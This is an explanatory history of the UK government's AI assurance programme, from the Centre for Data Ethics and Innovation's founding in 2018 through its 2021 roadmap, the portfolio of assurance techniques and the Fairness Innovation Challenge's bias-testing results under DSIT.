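# Who has led the UK government's AI assurance programme, from the CDEI to DSIT and after

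## 2018 to 2021: the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the idea of AI assurance

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. For example, a company that buys software to sort job applications may want evidence that it works and does not discriminate, and an outside firm may be able to supply that evidence. Since 2021 the UK government has tried to create a market for this kind of checking. The programme began at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which ministers set up in 2018 inside the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The CDEI was renamed in 2024 and merged in January 2025 into its parent department, by then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT itself closed in July 2026. Ministers set the direction throughout, and civil servants did the work. In the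 early years a chair and board of outside experts also had a say, but less of one after 2021.

### What assurance means

The idea of AI assurance comes from accountancy. A company's directors draw up its accounts, and investors and lenders need to know whether to believe them. Because they cannot inspect the books themselves, an independent auditor does so, compares the accounts with published standards and reports a conclusion. In *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), the CDEI adopted the accounting profession's five elements of assurance. The first is a three-party relationship: a responsible party whose work is in question, a practitioner who examines it, and an assurance user who relies on the result. The other four are a subject that the practitioner can measure consistently, criteria to measure it against, enough evidence of the right quality, and a conclusion.

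For the recruitment software, the responsible party might be the developer, the practitioner might be a testing firm, and the user might be the employer. The subject could be whether the software scores equally qualified applicants differently according to their ethnicity, and the criterion could be a maximum difference in scores that everyone agreed beforehand. The firm would run a large and realistic set of applications through the software and report whether the difference stayed within the limit.

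AI often needs checking at more than one point in its supply chain. The CDEI's *The need for effective AI assurance*, the first of three blog posts in April 2021, compared AI with a supermarket ready meal. The shopper and the supermarket both rely on food standards, which in turn depend on checks at the factory and on the farm. An employer who buys hiring software off the shelf is in much the same position, because somebody else chose the data that went into it.

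The people who need the evidence also want different things from it. The CDEI's *User needs for AI assurance* (2021) lists six groups: government policymakers, regulators, executives who buy or deploy AI, developers, frontline staff, and the individuals affected by the system. A regulator wants confirmation that a system complies with its rules, while a rejected job applicant needs to understand enough to exercise their rights. Some of these interests conflict. Developers may argue that they only supply a tool, which executives must use properly, and executives may answer that developers must make it work. The CDEI thought that both might be responsible and noted that regulators had not yet issued guidance to settle the matter.

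All of them want what the CDEI called justified trust. People sometimes trust a system that does not deserve it and run risks they have not noticed. They may also distrust a good system and lose its benefits. To avoid both errors, an organisation has to find out whether its system is trustworthy. It then has to explain the evidence in terms its audience can use, because a technical report that satisfies an engineer may mean nothing to a job applicant.

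The CDEI's roadmap describes these main techniques:

- In an impact assessment, an organisation tries to anticipate a system's effects on matters such as equality, human rights, data protection or the environment.
- In a bias audit, an auditor studies a system's inputs and outputs for unfair differences, for example by submitting two equally good CVs under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds.
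- In a compliance audit, a reviewer checks whether a company follows its own policies, outside regulations and the law.
- In certification, an independent body attests that a product, service, organisation or person has met an objective standard.
- In a conformity assessment, assessors use testing, inspection or certification to establish that a product meets the expectations specified or claimed for it before it reaches the market.
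- In performance testing, testers measure a system against quantitative requirements or benchmarks that they have fixed in advance.
- In formal verification, engineers use mathematical proof to establish whether a system satisfies stated requirements.

Accreditation sits one level above these. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, checks that the people who test, inspect and certify are competent to do so.

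The CDEI arranged the techniques along a spectrum, with impact assessment at one end and formal verification at the other. Impact assessment needs judgement because it deals with harms that nobody can yet observe. Canada's government, for example, requires its departments to complete a questionnaire about automated decision systems, with 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation. Formal verification suits only properties that engineers can state exactly, so nobody can formally guarantee that a system's outputs are fair.

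### Compliance assurance and risk assurance

Before it settled on a spectrum, the CDEI divided AI assurance into two types. *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), the third of the April posts, defines compliance assurance as comparing a system with an existing set of standards, and risk assurance as asking open-ended questions about how the system works and what harm it might do. Compliance assurance includes formal verification, compliance audit, certification and accreditation. Risk assurance includes impact assessment, bias audit and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

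The practical difference is who may do the checking. Compliance assurance needs independent third parties both to write the standard and to test against it, because its purpose is to let strangers rely on the result. In risk assurance, an outsider can contribute expertise or a fresh view, but the organisation's own executives may make the judgement.

Much of the argument was about confusion over terms and methods. People used "audit" to mean both a check of accounts or legal compliance and an experiment with a system's inputs and outputs. The CDEI saw policymakers call for impact assessments to check compliance, which led to complicated and burdensome exercises. Others expected compliance audits to achieve broader aims better suited to an impact assessment.

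The CDEI held that both families were necessary because each makes up for the other's weaknesses. A fixed standard gives consistent results across many firms but takes little account of local circumstances. An open inquiry can draw on what an organisation knows about its own setting, but it depends on good judgement, is easier for large organisations with dedicated staff, and may miss risks that worry other people. The CDEI therefore proposed using standard checks for the basic quality and safety problems that recur everywhere, and impact assessments for the rest. Developers would look for bias internally and then submit that work to an outside test, which would give them a reason to do the internal work well.

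The line between risk assurance and compliance assurance is not firm. A bias audit counts as risk assurance, but if a regulator set a numerical limit on disparities, the same audit would become a compliance check. The larger problem was that compliance assurance depended on standards that did not exist. The CDEI said the main barrier was the lack of common agreement on what standards AI systems should meet and what an AI audit should cover. It also doubted that any one definition of fairness would ever be accepted in all contexts. In 2021, a firm that wanted to audit AI mostly lacked the kind of agreed rules that financial auditors use.

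### An advisory body under DCMS

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) had a different job before it worked out the idea of AI assurance. The chancellor announced the centre in the 2017 Autumn Budget, and in June 2018 the culture secretary, Matt Hancock, opened a public consultation on its role. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018), the centre would advise government on gaps in the rules for data and AI. It would not regulate anything, because regulators already covered the sectors where people used AI. Its staff would report directly to its board. The department also intended to put the centre on a statutory footing, so that an Act of Parliament would give it its own legal existence and duties, and called this "critical" to its long-term capacity, independence and authority.

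That same month the government named Roger Taylor as chair. Taylor had co-founded the health data company Dr Foster and, as the Royal Statistical Society (RSS) noted, was then chair of the exams regulator Ofqual. In November Hancock's successor, Jeremy Wright, appointed eleven board members. The UK government's *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) lists them, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the fertility expert Robert Winston, the Bishop of Oxford Steven Croft, and the machine-learning researcher Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute.

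The government gave Taylor and the board three functions: to analyse risks and opportunities, to agree and set out best practice, and to advise on the need for action. In *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), its response to the consultation, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) also promised that the government would answer the centre's substantive recommendations within six months and that the secretary of state would lay the centre's annual report before Parliament. At first, the centre was an advisory committee of DCMS, staffed by the department's civil servants, and the chair had to agree each year's work with the secretary of state. The minister Margot James told the Commons that the government wanted the centre to be "totally independent of the Government in due course", as reproduced in Streetguide's *Parliamentary Debate*.

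Taylor was relaxed about the delay. In the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019), he told MPs that it was right to secure an advisory body's independence in law, but that in practice it would not make "the blindest bit of difference" because his board would act independently anyway. Until there was a statute, he said, the board's independence depended on how its members behaved. He hoped the government would address the matter early in 2020. When Darren Jones asked what power the centre had if another department refused to cooperate, Taylor answered that it had none, except to say publicly what had happened.

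He chaired the centre two or three days a week. Its first executive director was Ollie Buckley, a civil servant who had been deputy director for the Digital Charter and data ethics at DCMS. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Oliver Buckley* describes him as the founding executive director, and Global Government Forum's *UK data ethics chief warns of threat to public trust* (2019) reports a speech he gave in that role in July 2019. The agenda for the CDEI's eighteenth board meeting, on 20 May 2021, still listed him as executive director, and the minutes record Felicity Burch as a guest who would take over in August.

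Under Taylor and Buckley the centre grew from 3 staff to 46, and its annual budget rose from £2.5 million in 2019/20 to £4.5 million in 2021/22, according to the CDEI's *Two year review* (2021). Its main products were two reviews that ministers had commissioned, on online targeting and on bias in algorithmic decisions. The assurance work grew out of the bias review. Taylor had told MPs in 2019 that the centre would look at auditing as part of that review. The finished review, published in November 2020, pointed to the need for industry standards and professional services to help organisations deal with biased algorithms. By then the CDEI had started a separate assurance programme, in which researchers at University College London ran four pilots on AI in industry. The published papers do not make clear who directed the programme day to day. The CDEI's author page *Madeleine Chang* credits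 Chang with the first and third of the April 2021 posts, but this does not show that Chang directed the programme.

Taylor's term ended that summer. In *Reflections from Roger Taylor*, Taylor (2021) praised the centre's reports and its work with partners but wrote that "we have lost ground over recent years". The UK had set out to lead the world in the debate on managing AI. Its model left regulation to each sector's regulator, supported by a central expert body, while the EU had led a movement towards general AI laws and new AI regulators. Taylor thought the UK had done too little to show that its alternative worked and still needed, among other things, standards for auditing.

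He also made the plainest case for assurance of anyone at the centre so far. AI, he wrote, "is like a drug, not like a bicycle". A buyer can tell whether a bicycle works by riding it, but a patient cannot judge a medicine by taking it. A buyer of AI likewise needs a lot of data, preferably gathered to an agreed standard. The comparison arguably also supports having a general regulator for AI, which Taylor was arguing against, because medicines need a regulator's licence before they go on sale.

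### The September 2021 statement

DCMS had been rethinking the centre for most of a year. The CDEI's minutes for November 2020 record a plan for strategic consultants to help clarify the centre's role. At the same meeting, board members told DCMS officials that the new National Data Strategy, the government's plan for using data across the economy and public services, generally left out ethics. By May 2021 the board was discussing a work programme on data sharing, responsible innovation in the public sector, and AI assurance. The culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, confirmed these themes in July in his *Letter from Secretary of State to Roger Taylor* (2021).

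The formal decision came on 10 September 2021, in a written statement by John Whittingdale, the minister for media and data. UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021) reproduces the statement as the government repeated it in the Lords. Whittingdale wrote that the CDEI's primary role would now be "operationalising government's data and AI policy". Its status as an expert committee was adequate for that role, he wrote, and the government did not plan to put it on a statutory footing "at this time". The CDEI would not have to report to Parliament separately from DCMS, and Parliament could scrutinise it like any other part of the department's work. He also announced a new advisory board, with Edwina Dunn of the old board as interim chair.

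Whittingdale did not mention assurance, but Burch did in a post published the same day, the CDEI's *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021). She listed it as one of three areas of work, alongside data sharing and public-sector projects, and promised a roadmap to make the UK a global leader in what she called an emerging industry.

The centre lost the promise of independence and its board lost most of its authority, although the formal change was modest because the centre had never left DCMS. In 2019 Taylor had said that the board signed off the annual letter to the secretary of state proposing the centre's work. Under the CDEI's terms of reference for 2021 to 2023, the new board advised on projects and priorities but had no responsibility for the budget, daily operations or the final sign-off of publications. If the board and the executive team could not resolve a dispute,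 it went to a director general at DCMS and, if necessary, to the secretary of state. When an MP later asked about the centre's governance, DCMS described the centre as "a team of civil servants supported by an expert advisory board", in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

Taylor had asked for some of this. His first piece of advice to the new board was that "the delivery is the policy", and a team inside a department is well placed to deliver. The CDEI's requirement that compliance assurance be independent also did not apply to the centre itself, which meant to encourage other people to check AI systems and did not plan to certify any. But its advice suffered, because officials whose main task was to carry out the government's policy now had to judge whether a voluntary market in assurance would be enough or the UK needed new law.

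The new board first met on 27 October 2021. Julia Lopez, the minister now responsible for data, gave the opening remarks and left before the board discussed its terms of reference and then assurance. Staff told members that the roadmap was forthcoming and that the government had committed in the National AI Strategy to publishing it. The CDEI's minutes attribute that briefing to "members of the CDEI team" and do not name the official in charge.

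## 2021 to 2023: the roadmap and the portfolio of assurance techniques

Felicity Burch had joined the CDEI as executive director in August 2021, two months before the new board first met. She had been director of innovation and digital at the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), the UK's largest business association. According to City AM's *Government’s data ethics centre poaches CBI digital director as new lead*, she ran the CBI's campaign for a national target on research spending and led its work on consumer trust in data. Before joining the CBI, she was a senior economist at the manufacturers' organisation EEF.

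In September 2021 Burch wrote that the task in 2018 had been to develop the right principles for data and AI, and was now to get organisations to apply them. She worried about lost innovation as well as harm, because a company that did not know how to use data in ways the public would accept might not try. In *Institutions of Innovation* (2023), she told Rory Daniels of the trade association techUK that her main priority for the coming year was to get more organisations using tools for trustworthy AI.

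The board had two interim chairs in this period. Edwina Dunn, a founder of the customer-data company Dunnhumby, served until January 2023. In *Reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board*, Dunn (2023) described her priorities as more attention to private-sector innovation, access to better data, and diversity. Neil Lawrence, the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge, then chaired the board until its members' terms ended in September 2023.

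No new board replaced the Advisory Board. In *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), the CDEI thanked the members and promised to keep seeking expert views "in an agile way", but did not explain why it would have no standing board. One member, Marion Oswald, wrote that governments needed "critical friends" and hoped that the CDEI would keep its distinct identity "despite the disbanding of the Advisory Board". By then the CDEI had also moved from DCMS to DSIT, which the government created in February 2023.

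### The 2021 roadmap

The CDEI published its roadmap on 8 December 2021. It credits no official as its author, but Chris Philp, the minister for tech and the digital economy, wrote the foreword. Philp described assurance as a "market-based" way to manage AI risks and a complement to regulation. He wanted something like the auditing or "kitemarking" (a visible mark of quality) that buyers rely on in other industries.

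Companies were already selling checks on AI, but the CDEI found that the market was small and fragmented. Buyers mainly feared bad publicity, so they concentrated on the issues most likely to embarrass them. There were still no agreed standards, so much of what was called AI auditing was closer to advice and relied on the auditor's own judgement. Over a fifth of the organisations that planned to use AI but did not yet do so told the CDEI that uncertainty about regulation and legal responsibility was a barrier.

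The CDEI set out six areas for action and gave each of them to particular groups:

| Area | Problem in 2021 | Who should act, and how | What the CDEI promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Few buyers, mostly concerned with reputation | Developers and buyers of AI should learn which risks they answer for and ask for evidence | A guide to assurance, workshops, and projects with police forces, councils and defence bodies |
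| Market | Small, fragmented and geared to developers | Government, regulators and companies should fill skills gaps and correct poor incentives | Meetings of practitioners to develop a full range of services |
| Standards | Many competing efforts, few of them useful for assurance | Standards bodies should agree how to measure risks and how organisations should manage AI | Advice on a pilot AI Standards Hub |
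| Profession | No agreed model | Professional and accreditation bodies should work out routes together | A forum for those bodies |
| Regulation | Scattered efforts by individual regulators | Regulators should turn their concerns into requirements that a checker can test | Advice on the AI white paper and on data protection reform |
| Independent research | Weak links with industry | Companies should give outside researchers room to find and report problems | Meetings between researchers and companies |

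Much of the plan depended on standards, which the CDEI sorted into four kinds. Foundational standards define terms. Process standards describe how an organisation should manage AI, and some allow an outside body to certify that it does. Measurement standards set out how to measure something, and performance standards specify how good the result must be. The CDEI wanted process and measurement standards first, because it thought people would rarely agree on performance. For recruitment software, a measurement standard could define how to calculate the gap between ethnic groups' scores and leave each regulator or employer to decide how large a gap was acceptable.

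The CDEI also warned against relying on test scores. A performance test shows only whether a system meets its specified requirements, and most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements.

The CDEI left open how an AI assurance profession should be organised. Professional bodies could charter individuals, as they do accountants, or accreditors could approve whole firms or single certification schemes. The CDEI favoured starting with single schemes, since each needs an agreed standard in only one area. It doubted that one compulsory qualification would ever cover the whole field, and thought this was probably a good thing because requiring one would keep new firms out.

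Under the plan, regulators could inspect AI themselves, as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) already did for data protection, and they could create work for private assessors by writing requirements precise enough to test. A working market would let regulators spend their limited staff time on the riskiest cases. The CDEI modelled the role of independent researchers on cyber security, where companies publish ways to report flaws and sometimes pay the people who find them.

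The CDEI envisioned a "thriving and effective" UK assurance industry within five years. Established professional firms, start-ups and public bodies would independently verify whether AI systems did what their makers claimed. The CDEI expected the industry to be worth billions of pounds if it grew like UK cyber security, which in 2019 had 43,000 full-time staff and added almost £4 billion to the economy. It offered few other measures for judging success later.

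Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of the business group techUK, praised the plan's ambition in the CDEI press release *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation publishes world first roadmap*. He also asked that the checks be "genuinely pro-innovation, proportionate and well aligned with existing standards and regulation".

### What companies told the CDEI in 2022

The CDEI spent the next year asking industry why it did not use assurance more, and published the findings in December 2022 as *Industry temperature check*. In a speaker biography, the OECD names Nuala Polo, a policy advisor in the CDEI's assurance team, as the report's lead author.

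For the research, the technology minister held two roundtables in March and April 2022, one with AI developers and the other with firms that sell assurance. The CDEI held a symposium with techUK, interviewed people in companies of various sizes, and ran an online survey that drew 41 respondents. The research concentrated on recruitment, finance, and connected and automated vehicles because their main risks differ: discrimination in recruitment, fraud and cyberattack in finance, and injury in vehicles.

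Survey respondents picked the three most pressing barriers in their sector. The CDEI ranked these among the results:

| Barrier | Recruitment | Finance | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge or skills | High | High | High |
| Lack of demand | High | Medium | High |
| Not knowing which techniques exist | Medium | High | Low |
| No clear examples of best practice | Not identified | High | High |
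| Uncertainty about regulation | Not identified | High | Low |
| No way to gain recognition for assurance work | Not identified | Low | High |

The rankings are rough because they rest on 41 answers across three sectors. The CDEI acknowledged that the gaps for recruitment might reflect a smaller sample, and its chapter on recruitment lists regulatory uncertainty as a key barrier even though survey respondents had not picked it. The participants were people who build, buy or check AI, so the research does not cover what evidence job applicants or borrowers would want.

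The interviews and discussions showed that recruitment firms often bought their tools from outside suppliers and assumed that the supplier had done the checks. Many did not know that they might have to monitor the tools themselves. In the vehicle sector, respondents complained of a lack of relevant standards, although one public database already listed more than 175. Smaller companies found standards expensive and slow to adopt, and senior managers who had never heard of responsible AI did not pay for it.

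Many participants preferred outside assessors to internal ones because outsiders are impartial. But each assessor might use its own metrics, and customers could not tell which was best, so they wanted assessors to be certified or accredited.

They also told the CDEI that complying with the law was a key reason to buy assurance, and that they hesitated to spend money on techniques that future rules might make useless. This was awkward for the government, which hoped that assurance would help it regulate lightly, because some of the intended customers were waiting to see what the rules would be.

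### Six lessons about certification

Because companies wanted a way to recognise good assessors, the CDEI looked at how other industries certify people and products. Early in 2023 its staff spoke to experts in fields including cyber security, aerospace, sustainability, nuclear safety and medical devices. They published the results that July in three blog posts, *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023). The CDEI, renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024, lists all three on the author pages of Emily Campbell-Ratcliffe and John McElroy.

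Their first lesson was that certification needs an agreed standard, and that in every sector they studied it was among the last parts of governance to mature. AI governance had not reached that stage by July 2023. The international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, was awaiting approval, a standard on impact assessment was in committee, and one on explaining AI systems had not reached a first draft. Campbell-Ratcliffe and McElroy concluded that voluntary certification might not yet be good enough to establish trust, but they wanted to start discussing it so that a suitable model would be ready when the standards were.

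The second lesson was to build a broad community of engineers, buyers, assessors and affected people, and the third was to balance robustness with flexibility. On the third, the CDEI warned in its second post of a "race to the bottom", in which poor certificates lead people to trust bad systems and doubt sound certificates. Complaints procedures help, as does removing certifiers that perform badly. Accreditors also have to set entry requirements high enough to keep out incompetent firms, but not so high that they exclude start-ups with better methods.

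The remaining lessons were that schemes should be transparent, adaptable and usable across borders, draw on a wide range of views, and monitor their results. The CDEI's third post explains well why this is hard for software. The product keeps changing, so the more detailed a certificate is, the sooner it goes out of date. Campbell-Ratcliffe and McElroy suggested assessing the system as a whole, as some cyber security schemes do, and paying less attention to individual metrics.

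They also thought companies would respond in different ways. Some would seek certification because of their values or brand, and a larger middle group would need a commercial reason. The least interested might need "top-down rules", which a voluntary programme could not supply.

Accountants had similar doubts about timing and quality. *The necessary foundations for good AI assurance*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), reports the view of a partner at a major accounting firm that too many routes to certification would dilute it.

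### The portfolio of assurance techniques

The portfolio was the CDEI's most direct answer to the 2022 research. In that research, companies said they did not know which techniques existed and asked for guidance on "what does good look like?". The CDEI launched the portfolio on 7 June 2023 as a public collection of case studies, which it had first developed with techUK. Polo's author page at the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit includes the launch post, CDEI's *From principles to practice* (2023). The portfolio opened with fourteen case studies, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *AI assurance portfolio of techniques published by CDEI*. GOV.UK's *Document type* listing showed 75 by November 2026.

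Organisations submit accounts of techniques they have used. Entries describe the approach and its limitations, and link to fuller reports and relevant standards. Readers can filter the portfolio by sector, business function, type of AI and assurance technique, and by whether the approach is technical, procedural or educational. The subjects range from a bias audit of testimonials written by a language model to the Food Standards Agency's work on software that decides which businesses to inspect first.

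The CDEI also matched each entry to the principles in the government's AI regulation white paper of March 2023. There are five:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

Each principle describes an outcome, and a technique is a way to gather evidence about whether a system achieves it. A bank worried about unfair lending could therefore look under fairness, narrow the list to financial services, and read how others had run a bias audit. The bank would learn that the technique is relevant, but not how much evidence would satisfy a regulator.

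One entry, the Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, deals with a government body that wants to use AI built by an outside company. In the CDEI's terms, the supplier is the responsible party and the government customer is the assurance user. The customer has to judge a system it did not build, so it needs the supplier to explain the system.

The institute lists two limitations of the approach. It requires expertise from several disciplines and considerable organisational capacity, which rules out many smaller buyers. It also depends on suppliers, who may be reluctant to share all relevant information with the customer. The CDEI foresaw this problem in 2021, when it wrote that companies might refuse outside audits to protect trade secrets. If a national security customer cannot count on full disclosure, a small employer buying recruitment software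 is probably in an even weaker position. The entry links to the institute's full report and a policy brief.

Nobody appears to vet the techniques in the portfolio. DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, the official guidance, says that inclusion is not a government endorsement of the technique or the organisation. It names no reviewer and sets no test for techniques to pass. Some contributors are describing their own products. Three of the ten examples in GOV.UK's listing come from FairNow, which offers an AI governance platform. Yet Polo, replying to a reader's comment under CDEI's *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022), called the portfolio "a best practice resource". It is useful as a catalogue, but a company can't use it to find out which of two bias audits is better.

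### Whether a voluntary market rewards weak checks

The main objection to the programme stems from the lack of vetting. A company that wants a favourable report usually chooses and pays the assessor. Without an agreed standard, its customers cannot easily tell a demanding check from a lenient one, so a lenient assessor can charge less and please more clients. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together several UK regulators, found that the services on sale range widely, from light advice to a check of a system's full life cycle.

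The CDEI itself set out much of this case in 2021. It warned of "ethics washing", in which companies pay for the checks that improve their reputation and neglect the rest. It also wrote that certifying a system without a standard could give people false confidence. It noted that even mature assurance systems fail, citing Volkswagen, which programmed cars to show false emissions figures in tests, and the credit rating agencies, which gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. Barrance, Kazim and colleagues (2022), in *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap*, also highlight ethics washing. All six worked at Holistic AI, an assurance company that the CDEI had used as an example, so they had an interest in the matter.

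The CDEI replied that the market would not work alone. Customers would learn from standards what an assessor had checked, regulators would set requirements, accreditors would "check the checkers", and researchers and journalists would expose bad work. The CDEI thought the alternatives were worse, because regulators on their own could not check enough systems and developers who assessed themselves would not be independent. It accepted that some failures would still happen and that preventing them would take constant scrutiny.

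This is a reasonable defence of a mature system, but it does not cover the years before the standards and accreditors are in place, and the CDEI could not order other bodies to supply them. The Volkswagen case suggests that even standards and accreditors may not be enough, because the company cheated on an official test backed by a regulator.

A better argument for starting early is that assessors learn by doing the work. Campbell-Ratcliffe and McElroy raised the possibility that early voluntary certification might help good schemes mature. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), a study of professionalisation, also cites earlier research in which market forces appeared to be a strong incentive for better practice. The CDEI's interviews partly support this, since many companies believed assurance gave them a competitive edge. But the same companies wanted to know what the law would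 require, and in 2023 two CDEI authors doubted that people could yet place much trust in voluntary certificates. On the evidence from this period, the objection still holds, at least for certification.

### The vision five years later

The five years end on 8 December 2026. *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly*, from BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, gives an estimate for the UK's AI assurance industry in 2024 of over £1 billion and around 12,500 jobs. These figures are well below those for the cyber security industry, which the CDEI had held up as a model, although the two sets of estimates may not measure the same things.

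The CDEI had also hoped that independent checking would become normal, but there has been less progress on this. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, which is not limited to the UK, describes independent assurance as "still underutilized" and reports that assessors often struggle to access the systems and documents they need.

Standards have developed faster than the AI assurance profession. The AI Standards Hub opened in 2022, and in December 2023 the international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for certifiers to work from. In 2021 the CDEI promised a forum of professional and accreditation bodies, including BCS, to find the best route to a profession. Professional bodies are still working on that question in 2026, through a consortium that BCS has led since June.

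## Late 2023 to January 2025: the fairness challenge, the guidance and AI Management Essentials

The CDEI lost its advisory board in September 2023. On 6 February 2024 it became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA), still a directorate of DSIT. DSIT said in *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024) that the new name would "more accurately reflect its mission" of developing tools that help organisations adopt AI responsibly. The name dropped "ethics" and added "adoption", which suited a body that ministers had told in 2021 to put government policy into practice. Felicity Burch stayed on as executive director.

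Emily Campbell-Ratcliffe led the assurance work as Head of AI Assurance. Her job was to help an AI assurance industry grow in the UK. She already held the post before the CDEI was renamed, according to her OECD profile, *Emily Campbell-Ratcliffe*, but her published biographies do not date the appointment. She had previously led the CDEI's monitoring of emerging technologies and, before that, worked on AI governance in the private sector. Her Responsible Technology Adoption Unit author page, *Emily Campbell-Ratcliffe*, includes posts from the pandemic on uses of AI against COVID-19 and the 2023 series on certification.

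She also represented the UK at the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance, according to the human resources body CIPD's *Emily Campbell-Ratcliffe*, and belonged to two OECD expert groups, one on AI risk and accountability and the other on computing and climate. She sat on ART/1, a committee that helps develop global technical standards for AI, according to Big Data World's *Emily Campbell-Ratcliffe*. These seats gave the government some say in the standards its programme depended on, which it could not write alone.

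### The Fairness Innovation Challenge

In June 2023 the CDEI asked organisations for real examples of AI systems that might treat people unfairly, so that it could build a competition around them. According to the CDEI's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023), developers often lacked the data on ethnicity, sex or disability that they needed to look for bias, and they struggled to choose among many statistical definitions of fairness. Some ways of correcting bias might also break UK law. For example, adjusting a skewed hiring model by giving more weight to a disadvantaged group might count as positive discrimination.

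The competition opened on 16 October 2023. In DSIT's *New innovation challenge launched to tackle bias in AI systems*, the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, offered up to £400,000 for as many as three projects. DSIT noted that many bias-audit tools on the market came from the United States and often did not fit UK law. Innovate UK, the national innovation agency, ran the competition with the CDEI. Two regulators, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), agreed to advise the winners.

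Innovate UK's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023) let applicants work on a health model from King's College London or propose a system of their own. Each project had to take a "socio-technical" approach, which means studying the people and institutions around a system as well as its statistics. It also had to cover at least two of four stages: obtaining demographic data, detecting bias, reducing it, and monitoring the system afterwards. The grant would pay all of a project's costs up to £130,000. Winners had to publish a paper on their results and make any new method or tool open source.

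The challenge received 75 submissions, according to The Open University's *£100k grant for OU’s AI fairness project*. Assessors chosen by DSIT and Innovate UK picked four, one more than planned, and the total funding rose to over £465,000. NIHR Maudsley BRC's *King’s College London announced winner of the Government’s AI Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2024) lists the assessors' criteria as potential impact, innovation and fit with the principles in the AI white paper.

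| Lead organisation | Sector | What the team tested | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Open University | Higher education | OU Analyse, which alerts tutors to students who may need help | £103,911 |
| Coefficient Systems, with Bays Consulting | Recruitment | Language models ranking CVs | £100,000 |
| Alan Turing Institute | Finance | FinBERT, which rates the sentiment of financial text | No separate figure |
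| King's College London | Healthcare | CogStack Foresight, used to predict cardiac arrest in hospital | No separate figure |

The figure for Coefficient comes from ACE (2024). ACE is a Home Office innovation programme through which the two companies had met. Given the total, the Alan Turing Institute and King's probably each received nearly the maximum of £130,000.

The projects ended in March 2025, and DSIT published the results that December in *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). In the recruitment experiment, Coefficient and Bays used a language model to write eight CVs for each of four jobs, which differed only in the applicant's name. They then asked language models to rank the CVs, and repeated this 200 times per job with each model. A fair model would have favoured no group over so many runs, but the team found racial and gender bias. The direction of the bias also changed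 with the job. One model preferred women and black candidates for a human resources role, and men and Asian candidates for a senior software engineering role.

An employer therefore cannot test a tool on one vacancy and assume it will be fair on the next. But the experiment does not show how biased commercial screening tools are, because the team gave its CVs directly to language models. The team reviewed commercial tools separately and found that many were "black boxes" that outsiders could not examine. The team also released Fairground, an open-source toolkit that developers can use to test their own screening software.

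At King's, Zina Ibrahim's team ran Foresight on more than 10,000 patient records. The model did worse for patients with short records, such as younger people and emergency admissions. It relied too much on coded diagnoses and too little on laboratory results and vital signs. Hospitals had also under-identified cardiac arrest in women, and the training data carried that error into the model. After the team redesigned the model and added clinical guidelines, it performed steadily on short records. Clinicians at a workshop agreed with it about 90% of the time. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the gender problem was fixed, because clinicians' past judgements helped cause it. DSIT gives no error rates for women and men before and after the change.

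Miriam Fernandez's team at the Open University chose two measures of fairness. Statistical parity difference compares how often a model gives a favourable prediction to each group. Equal opportunity compares how often the model correctly predicts success for the people in each group who do succeed. A model can pass one test and fail the other. The team found that levels of gender and disability bias varied between course modules. It also held focus groups with tutors, who generally trusted the alerts but also used their own judgement.

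The Turing team had the least clear result. It compared FinBERT's ratings of text about the Global North and the Global South and found no significant disparity. It also found that the model performed inconsistently on real news, and that adding a strongly positive sentence or a large number could change its rating. DSIT nevertheless wrote that all four projects had "detected some level of bias", though the FinBERT finding is better described as a lack of robustness.

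### What the projects learned about the law

UK data protection law treats information such as ethnicity and health as special category data, which organisations need an extra legal condition to process. The ICO said developers should not avoid such data for this reason when it is essential to their purpose. The Open University had used it to improve support for disadvantaged students, and discussed with the ICO how to limit what tutors and administrators could each see. Coefficient and the Turing team were short of personal data, so they generated synthetic data. Synthetic data can show how a model responds to a name, but not what happened to an employer's real applicants.

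The EHRC worked with the teams on when bias might amount to unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, and on the right to private and family life in the Human Rights Act. It wanted developers to begin by asking what problem they were solving and whether only AI could solve it, because the answers affect whether they can justify using sensitive data.

The challenge aimed to test how methods of correcting bias could comply with the law, and it gave four teams and two regulators useful experience with that question. But neither regulator said how large a difference between groups would be unlawful, so a company commissioning a bias audit would still have to choose and defend its own limit.

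### Introduction to AI assurance

While the assessors were choosing winners, the assurance team was writing a guide for organisations unfamiliar with assurance. DSIT's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) came out on 12 February 2024, with a foreword by Camrose and no official credited as author. Campbell-Ratcliffe and two colleagues signed the post that launched it, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *How the ‘Introduction to AI assurance’ guide is supporting government’s innovative approach* (2024).

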